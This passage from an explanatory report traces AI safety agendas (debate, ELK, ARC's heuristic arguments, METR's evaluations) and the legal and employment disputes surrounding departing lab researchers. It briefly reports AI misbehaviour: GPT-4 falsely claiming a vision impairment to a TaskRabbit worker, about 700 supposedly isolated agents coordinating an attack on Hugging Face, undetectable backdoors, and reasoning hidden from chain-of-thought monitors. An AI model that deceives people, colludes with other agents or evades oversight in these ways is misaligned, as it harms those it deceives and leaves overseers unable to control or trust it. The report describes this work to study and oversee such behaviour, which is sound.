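With that restriction, an honest prover can always win, and an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is obfuscated. The estimator does not need much more computing power than the prover. In the proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself.

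The first version of the theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, academics who were not original authors, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors.

The result describes how ideal players would behave, but it does not show that training real AI systems would produce such players. It also assumes that people judge the final, simple subclaims well enough.

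### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers at other organizations ran most of the tests with judges. Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University had people debate questions about a story that the judge had not read. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. The researchers hired half of the university's debate team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about these experiments. They compared debate with "consultancy", a stand-in for RLHF in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct only half of the time.

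In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with AI debaters, using both people and weaker AI models as judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes their finding that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. This was a further reason to prefer debate.

Later experiments gave less consistent results. The last two rows of this table come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which recorded judges' beliefs before the debate to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew.

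| Judge | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging human debaters | One consultant | 74% | 84% |
| People judging AI debaters | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker AI judging AI debaters | No help | 48% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | Its own view before the debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Its own view before the debate | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The results for AI judges still matter a great deal in practice because, under the 2018 plan, AI models trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates. Human time was considered too expensive for people to judge them all.

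In the first three rows, the judge could not see the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in 2024, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything, the results were mixed. This is a concern because debate is meant to help people supervise an AI that reasons better than they do.

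*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation based on experiments with programming and logic tasks whose answers a computer can verify. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just believing them. In two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge and debate made no difference. The judges in these pairings also checked the answers far less often once a critic had spoken. Removing the rounds of rebuttal did not measurably change the results, so a single critique delivered most of the benefit. If that finding holds more widely, much of the debate may be unnecessary on tasks like these. We can infer little from it about questions that no computer can verify, where later rounds should matter according to the theory.

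Debate may not be the best format for weak judges either. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement together and presented the result. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. People supervising a superintelligence would be in the position of the weakest judges. But the comparison across judges used only one pair of AIs, so the finding needs repeating.

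### What stayed behind

DeepMind continued both theoretical and experimental work on debate after Irving left. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were still working with him in February 2026, when they published *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) with him and several colleagues. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has its own version of the agenda. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about Anthropic's research, traces the company's work on debates between AIs with a human moderator back to the 2018 paper. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* thanks Irving, among others. The Australian government has also paid for debate research, through the project behind *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

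The outcome at UK AISI is harder to assess because it is unclear how much alignment research the institute still does itself. Irving stayed on as an adviser, but Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of its Alignment Team helped him found Resolution, and more of the team followed. The team had also run the £30 million Alignment Project, which funded outside researchers.

Debate is thus a clear case of duplication. It survived Irving's moves partly because theorists need little equipment and can work together across employers. His own time was scarcer. By the end of his job at UK AISI, he spent about 80% of his time advising on a broad range of AI risks and only 20% on alignment, although the institute supported the alignment work and he called the job his favourite to date. He left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area.

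### Resolution

Irving and his co-founders launched their nonprofit as Sequent in June 2026. Two weeks later, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would be called Resolution, because a friend and former colleague had founded a company named Sequent about a month before them.

Resolution combined researchers from UK AISI with Timaeus, a group that works on alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Daniel Murfet, its head of research, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to do this work. Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It was approaching 30 after a couple of months, according to a recruitment notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. By then it had a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving.

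Its founders want stronger reasons to believe that an AI that behaves well in training will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world. They think the labs' methods work, but that no one understands when they will stop working. They hope to prove that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour unlikely under certain assumptions, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. They do not expect to prove that a real neural network is safe, and they acknowledge that each of their research bets may fail.

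Debate is useless if its honest outcome exists in principle but training never reaches it. Timaeus's theory of learning might show which outcomes training does reach and when during training an intervention would have the most effect. Debate could help decide what to teach the model at that point.

### One large organization or several small ones

The founders' main argument for a single organization is speed. Separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will have very few exchanges if superintelligence arrives within a few years, while people who share a building can talk every day. The history of debate research gives this argument only mixed support. Researchers at a government institute, a lab and two American universities wrote the current version of the prover-estimator paper together, and academics from outside the original team corrected its main theorem. They might have been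 faster at one organization, but they didn't need a shared employer. The argument is much stronger for someone who expects superintelligence by 2029 than in 2045.

The founders also point out that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has changed how labs train their largest models. They attribute this partly to size, since small groups cannot afford the engineering. Another explanation is that labs have seen little reason to adopt methods whose benefits are still theoretical. A large staff would help with the engineering but would not persuade a lab to use a method that slowed its training or weakened its models.

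Their third argument is that a large organization can spread the cost of security, which labs may demand before sharing their newest models, over many projects, and that donors can more easily give it large sums. The weakness is that all the projects depend on the same management and, for now, on one funder. Several small organizations might also share a funder, but they would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant to fund research elsewhere.

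Resolution has a federated structure to keep the advantages of small teams. A handful of research directors choose their own direction, culture and staff, and report to Irving. One of the first groups to join has already voiced reservations. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen introduced five researchers who study the basic theory of minds in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI risk long before the current boom. He wrote that their work, like most AI safety research, would probably be of little use if superintelligence came soon, and that delaying it was generally a higher priority. He had worried that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research might also speed up AI in general, though his best guess was that it would not. His team did not want its decision to join to be taken as an endorsement of everything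 else at Resolution.

Resolution can fairly count this as a success for the structure, since a more uniform organization might not have hired people who say such things. It is less encouraging for the argument from speed, because researchers who doubt each other's priorities may exchange fewer ideas than the founders hope, even in the same building.

### Independence from the labs

The founders could have joined a lab, which would have solved their problems with model access and security. They gave two reasons for staying outside. First, they said "we might need to yell", meaning that if they found only obstacles, they wanted to be free to say loudly that alignment is too hard. Second, they argued that safety research inside labs has settled on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that a newcomer promised freedom would still feel pulled towards urgent problems with current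 models.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the first reason in *Import AI 461*. Anthropic is one of the companies Resolution might have to criticize, and Clark saw value in an organization independent enough to raise the alarm if labs did something dangerous. Lab staff can also be blunt, as Evan Hubinger was in September when he agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning, but they depend on their employer's tolerance. Resolution will not be wholly independent either. It wants access to the labs' best models, and its recruitment notice lists "stronger partnerships with frontier companies" among the duties of its next senior hire. A lab that disliked its warnings could share models more slowly without giving a reason.

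DeepMind is a partial counterexample to the second reason, because it let Brown-Cohen and Piliouras continue with abstract theory for more than two years after Irving left. But they had joined a line of work that Irving started there as a team leader. Someone who arrived with an unfamiliar theoretical idea might find it harder to get the same freedom.

### Competition for senior researchers

Resolution admits that it may harm the rest of the field. Donors have money for more new groups than there are experienced researchers to start, and the founders wrote that they might worsen this shortage by recruiting the same people. They also do not plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and acknowledged that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers. Their suggestions for reducing the harm include sharing tools with smaller organizations and encouraging funders to support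 them.

The early hiring supports the concern. Resolution built its founding team from UK AISI and Timaeus, and its agent foundations group consists of people who already worked on alignment theory. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, which helps it compete with the labs but makes it harder for small groups to keep their staff. These researchers may achieve more together, with better funding and more compute, than they did apart. So far, though, Resolution has mostly hired experienced researchers and has brought few new people into the field.

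Before he left UK AISI, Irving invited experienced research directors to apply for his job. Resolution is now trying to hire from the same small group.

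## What became of the agendas that went to other nonprofits?

Paul Christiano, Irving's co-author on the 2018 debate proposal, started a nonprofit on a much smaller scale than Resolution. He announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, and by July 2022 it had received a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*.

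Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017, left to concentrate on theory. There is no sign that OpenAI had withdrawn support from his work. OpenAI continued the work on RLHF, and he continued to study the question behind it, which is how people can supervise an AI that knows things they don't.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first report, turned that question into a puzzle. In the version in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. A robber, or the AI itself, might tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still seems safe after it has gone. The AI may know this, and the researchers want it to tell them.

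1. They train a predictor, an AI that forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. To forecast well, it needs some internal picture of what is happening in the vault.
2. They add a reporter, a component that reads this internal picture and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.
3. They train the reporter on cases in which people can check its answers.

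Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the information inside the predictor into answers. The other works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and answers with that. They give the same answers whenever the cameras are reliable, so ordinary training cannot separate them. Their answers differ when someone has tampered with the cameras, which is when people need the reporter. If people mislabel some training cases, the second reporter will score better.

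Christiano and his colleagues worked on this without running experiments. One would propose a training method, and another would try to describe a plausible world in which it failed. They started over whenever they found a convincing counterexample, so the work needed people and time but almost no compute. ARC ran a public contest in early 2022, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem.

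Working this way makes it hard to tell whether the research is making progress. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the puzzle as philosophically sensible but reports difficulty turning it into experiments on current models.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC then looked for a way to explain why a model's predictions are correct. Normally the model predicts that the camera will show the diamond because the diamond is there. If researchers could identify that reason, they could raise an alarm when the model made the same prediction for a different reason, such as a tampered camera. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

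The agenda requires an explanation of how a neural network behaves, but such networks are too large and irregular for mathematical proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) instead studies heuristic arguments, the informal reasoning mathematicians use to estimate things they cannot prove.

Twin primes are a standard example. These are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number $N$, about one number in $\ln N$ is prime. If the primality of one number told us nothing about the number two places further on, the share of numbers that start a pair would be

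$$\frac{1}{(\ln N)^2}$$

or about one in 191 near a million. But the two are linked, since if one is odd the other is too. Allowing for links like this raises the estimate to about one in 145, which agrees closely with actual counts. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

The rule is to assume two things are independent until someone points out a connection, and then revise the estimate. Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could apply this rule to any calculation, accepting good arguments and rejecting misleading ones. They left finding such an algorithm as an open problem.

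### Beating random sampling

Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledged in *Competing with sampling* that ARC had no clear measure of its progress for several years. The paper describes the goal ARC adopted in 2025. The usual way to learn how a neural network behaves is to run many random inputs through it and average the results. ARC wants to estimate the same average at least as accurately, in the same computing time, by reasoning from the network's structure. It calls the belief that this is always possible the matching sampling principle.

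This matters for safety when catastrophes are rare. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. The chance of a catastrophe is one in $10^{18}$, so researchers would need about $10^{18}$ random samples to measure it. If they know the three conditions, they can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply, which takes around three million samples. A lab could then train the model to lower the estimate without ever seeing it cause a catastrophe.

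Real networks will not divide so neatly. ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, since an algorithm will use them. Chris Olah's interpretability research aims at explanations that people can understand.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, gave the first substantial evidence that the approach can work. They studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. Instead of running inputs through the network, their algorithm tracks statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first cumulants are averages, the next are variances and covariances, and later ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. For a network $n$ neurons wide and an error of $\varepsilon$, the two methods take time proportional to

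$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{cumulants: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

so the advantage grows with the width of the network, provided the required error is small enough. On networks with four hidden layers, each 256 neurons wide, the algorithm outperformed sampling in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It did especially well on rare events. An earlier ARC experiment on small language models had gone the other way, with a method inspired by its theory doing worse than a form of sampling that searches for the inputs most likely to cause the rare output.

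These networks were untrained, with random connections, and the abilities that worry people come from training. Mike Winer, one of the authors, writes in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding the structure that training adds. He also writes that nobody has stated mechanistic anomaly detection as a precise conjecture, and that it is mostly set aside for now. He is speaking for himself, not for ARC.

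Winer also describes a problem that could make ARC dependent on the labs. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a model's parameters were that opaque, studying the finished model would be hopeless, so ARC plans to observe the structure as it forms during training. ARC can fund its own theoretical work on tiny networks, but to apply the theory to a frontier model, it would need a lab to either let it observe the training or run the method on its behalf.

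### ARC's expansion

Christiano left ARC for a government job in 2024. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on RLHF and interpretability at OpenAI, served as executive director, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. ARC's *Full-time researchers* lists five people, including both men, so ARC remains far smaller than Resolution.

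Christiano expects the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to grow quickly, and it has been recruiting a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research. ARC has also announced a contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Winer thinks academics could each adapt the method to a type of system they know well.

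Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its staff redundant. He regards the work as a backup in case existing alignment methods fail, which he thinks has a 20–30% chance of happening before AI broadly surpasses people. He most doubts the assumption that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to behave that way, and gives it less than even odds. If the plan is failing, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within a year, which it could not have promised in 2021.

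### METR and its dependence on the labs

ARC also produced a second organization with a very different method. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, joined ARC and set up ARC Evals, a project to test whether AI models could do dangerous things. It became independent in December 2023 as METR. Christiano advised it and sat on its board, but according to METR's page *Paul Christiano*, he is no longer affiliated with it. On its recruitment page, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, ARC warns applicants not to confuse the two organizations.

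ARC and METR have very different needs. ARC can work for years on networks it makes itself, while METR's findings are about particular commercial models, most of which only their owners can run without restrictions. Anyone can pay to use a model once it is released, but by then a warning may come too late. An evaluator may also need a version without safety training, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. It also helps to see the model's reasoning, which companies often withhold, and to train the model further on the task, since a weak result may only mean that nobody tried hard enough to get a better one.

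The team's first well-known test, on GPT-4 in early 2023, had several of these limits. OpenAI gave the team access before release, but not to the final version, and did not let the team fine-tune the model. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money without help, and concluded that it could not do so effectively. In one exercise, with a researcher's help, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Barnes published more about the work on GPT-4 and Claude on 19 March 2023, five days after GPT-4's release, according to the list in LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center*.

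METR's later research relies less on private access. In March 2025 it published a way to compare models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The researchers timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and calculated the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The measure is a poor guide to vaguely defined jobs or teamwork, but it gave governments and companies a number they could follow from year to year.

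In July 2025 METR reported a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They could use AI tools on a random half of the tasks. They expected the tools to save about a quarter of their time and afterwards believed they had saved a fifth, but they took 19% longer when the tools were allowed. The trial covered only early-2025 tools and programmers who knew the code well, so it is poor evidence about newer models.

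Closer access sometimes came with conditions. For METR's assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI provided the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said its other reports had not required such approval. METR accepts free model access and compute credits from labs but says it does not take payment for evaluations. A grant of about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative, has supported it since 2024.

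METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An outside group can reconstruct events like these only if the company shares its records.

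At OpenAI, Barnes looked for a way to train AI through human judgement, whereas METR measures what AI can do and how it misbehaves. These measurements can show a lab that it has a problem, but they don't solve it. METR has arguably influenced company policy more than Barnes could have as one researcher on debate, because, as ARC Evals, it helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

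### Christiano in government and on OpenAI's board

Christiano moved into evaluation when he became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On his website, Christiano describes his role under both names as technical lead. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, so the institute depended on the labs much as METR did, although a company has more to lose by refusing a government than by refusing a nonprofit.

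He gave up the full-time post in 2026 and still advises CAISI one day a week. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety practices. Under terms the company accepted from Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the committee can order the company to hold back a model. At CAISI he now stays out of all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

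In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and called these subjective guesses. He said his appointment neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every lab by behaviour they can verify from outside.

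That warning was sensible, since a company gains credibility from a respected critic on its board whether or not it takes his advice. Christiano remained outspoken after joining. In the Hinton Lectures that autumn, he said the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects the real risk to be lower because he thinks people will take some precautions.

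Christiano has more formal power over OpenAI now than he had as an employee. Returning to the company with his research would not have given him that power, and ARC's theory remains a separate project. If the theory produces a usable method, OpenAI may be more willing to try it because its inventor sits on the committee. He would then be judging the safety of a company that was using his own organization's work.

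### Auditing, forecasting and formal guarantees

Miles Brundage's new organization returned to an earlier form of his agenda. In 2020, while at OpenAI, he led a large group of researchers who proposed ways for AI developers to prove their claims, including outside audits. Meyer reports that Brundage's job later narrowed from testing methods and AI governance to preparing for superhuman AI. In his resignation post, Brundage wrote that companies cut corners partly because safety is hard to verify.

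In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of frontier labs. It had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million. Its researchers work out what auditors should examine and how much confidence different kinds of access can justify, but AVERI does not plan to carry out the audits itself. It therefore needs no compute and can publish freely, but its work will matter only if governments, insurers or customers make labs submit to audits.

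Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written forecasts about AI before joining OpenAI's governance team, also continued his earlier work after resigning. He founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit funded by grants and donations. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research. In one ending the company races ahead and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down. The group later published a new forecasting model that gave a later date for automation. A forecaster who leaves a lab can describe its possible failures more bluntly than an employee can, but loses access to the unreleased AI models that might show whether the forecast is right.

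The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which opened in August 2026, is still doing technical research. According to RESI, Adam Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to found it with the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. At OpenAI, Kalai had co-written a theoretical explanation of why language models make things up. RESI's founders argue that testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. They want to define safety precisely and design systems that provably meet the definition under stated assumptions, as modern cryptography does for secrecy.

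Cryptographers also have experience with negative results. In 2022 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find. A similar obstacle led ARC to plan on watching training. RESI intends to publish its ideas early and test promising ones in real systems, and it expects visiting researchers to carry ideas to and from the labs. When it described these plans, it had not yet chosen topics or leaders for its working groups.

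Rishub Jain started a nonprofit in June 2026 to work on human oversight of AI, which he had also studied at Google DeepMind. In 2024 he and colleagues there reported that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed them its verdict and explanation, and judged better when it showed only the evidence it had found. Research like this is fairly easy to move out of a lab because much of its cost is paying people to make judgements. Jain seems to have kept his subject without turning to policy, but his organization is too new to judge how well the move has worked.

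### Google's ethics researchers

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, lost their jobs before most of these organizations existed. They studied the harm that AI systems already do, such as treating some groups of people worse than others, more than the risk of losing control of future systems. In 2020 they and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the environmental impact of large language models, the biases the models learn from huge collections of text, and how easily people mistake fluent writing for understanding.

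Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and that it left out recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google had often approved papers submitted just as late. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and Google refused them and accepted her resignation. Gebru says that she had only offered to discuss a leaving date and that Google fired her.

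Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. As with OpenAI's dismissals in 2026, the company cited a breach of its rules, and the researcher's supporters saw the dismissal as retaliation.

The paper came out in March 2021. That December, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors. One of its first projects used satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes South African neighbourhoods. It later worked with the poorly paid people who label data for AI companies. DAIR studies subjects that companies that sell products have little reason to pursue, and its researchers don't need access to a frontier model.

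Mitchell joined Hugging Face. At Google, she and Gebru had proposed model cards, short documents that record what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Hugging Face made them a standard part of its platform, so developers outside Google now write them too. Google kept a responsible AI group under a new leader, Marian Croak, and still publishes its own model cards, so Mitchell and Gebru's agenda ended up split between the three organizations.

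## What may departing researchers take with them?

The law generally lets departing researchers use public information and the skills they have learned, but not their employer's secrets. Margaret Mitchell could take model cards to Hugging Face because she, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues had published the idea in 2019. Google had dismissed her over documents she had moved out of the company. The hard cases involve unpublished information that a researcher remembers.

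### What a researcher may carry out

Published ideas are free to use because copyright covers the wording of a paper and the text of its code, but not the method. A lab can patent a method before publishing it, though patents were not decisive in any of the departures described so far.

Researchers may also take their skills with them. Courts in both California and England let people use the general knowledge and experience they gained in a job, even when the employer paid for the training. For a researcher, that includes the ability to recognize a broken experiment from its first few results.

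Colleagues are free to follow a departing researcher, but there are limits on recruiting them. An employee who recruits half the team for a rival while still employed may breach a duty of loyalty. Since 2018, California courts have mostly refused to enforce clauses that forbid former employees from hiring their old co-workers. English courts may enforce such a clause for a limited period, often six to twelve months. An enforceable clause could have made it hard for Anthropic's founders to hire the colleagues who followed them from OpenAI within months.

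### What the lab keeps

| What stays | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the parameters that training sets) | Trade secret law |
| Internal code | Copyright and trade secret law |
| Training data and human judgements | Trade secret law, plus privacy law for users' conversations |
| Unpublished results, including failures | Trade secret law and the confidentiality agreement |
| Inventions made on the job | The invention assignment agreement |

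US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A researcher who takes no files can still break the law by rebuilding a secret method from memory. Trade secrets can also include failures, since knowing that an expensive approach does not work could save a rival months. Serious cases are crimes, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account.

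In some states, a company can try to keep a former employee out of a new job by arguing that they would inevitably use its secrets there. California courts reject that argument and require evidence that the person has misused secrets or threatens to.

A confidentiality agreement can cover information that would not qualify as a trade secret. Federal law still lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars frontier labs from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It does not protect conversations with outside research groups.

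Invention assignment agreements give the employer the rights to what its staff invent. California exempts inventions that people make entirely on their own time and with their own equipment, unless these relate to the employer's business or research. The exemption gives safety researchers little protection, because an oversight method that one of them thinks up on a day off still relates to the lab's research. British law gives employers the inventions that staff make in the course of their normal duties.

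### Non-competes in California and Britain

California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since 1872. Since January 2024, its law has also covered clauses signed in other states, and workers can sue an employer that tries to enforce one. Jan Leike could therefore announce his move to Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a Texas court blocked it and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. California's ban still stands in 2026 because it rests on state law.

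British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and lasts no longer than is reasonable. In 2023 the government proposed a limit of three months but never legislated. A working paper in November 2025 set out options ranging from a limit on length to a complete ban, and the government took responses until February 2026. Unless Parliament adopts one of these options, judges will keep deciding what is reasonable.

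In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some Google DeepMind staff in London had non-competes of six months, and some senior researchers a year, during which Google kept paying them. Google said that it used the clauses selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that employees contacted him every week in despair about getting out of their contracts.

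A non-compete clause would not normally stop someone from joining a nonprofit or the government, so it should hinder safety researchers less than their colleagues who work on commercial models. Notice periods apply wherever a researcher goes next. Geoffrey Irving started at the UK's AI Security Institute about four months after leaving DeepMind, though the gap may have had causes other than a notice period.

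### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke it, could lose their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. For many, that equity was worth more than all their other savings.

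Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had given up equity to stay free to criticize the company. He said the equity had made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the clause an embarrassment and said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the clause and carried Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading closely, but they make his claim not to have known harder to believe. Vox also reported that the company could exclude former staff from the organized sales where they could sell their equity for cash. OpenAI could therefore pressure them without cancelling their equity.

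Within days OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the ban on criticizing the company unless the ban was mutual. They still had to keep confidential information secret. That July a co-founder of Anthropic admitted that his company had also put such bans in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them.

Jacob Coxon's case shows how much OpenAI's position has changed, since he accuses the company of gambling with people's lives and still owns shares in it. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, a Stanford professor asked him in November 2026 why he did not give up the shares, and he replied that he liked the money. He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested.

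### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three disagree with the company about what they were allowed to share while they worked there.

Balesni and Korbak studied chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers, which researchers can read to catch misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, the two led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that AI developers should preserve this ability. In August 2026 Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide the reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact when two outside safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing development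 so that safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal reports that investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had brought in to help analyse the attack. The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later the company fired all three.

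The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organizations | OpenAI had let him speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
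| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information, and the three fired researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Balesni and Korbak said in their first interview that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). Korbak wrote on X that he believed the cause was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think (The Indian Express, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*).

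OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

OpenAI would have given three different reasons whether it had found three separate breaches or was looking for pretexts. The researchers' claim that they were fired for contact with outsiders fits Balesni and Korbak better than Wang, whose stated offence had nothing to do with outsiders. OpenAI may have legal grounds for withholding details from the public, but these would not explain why it gave the three nothing in writing. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says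 the company told him exactly which action led to his firing.

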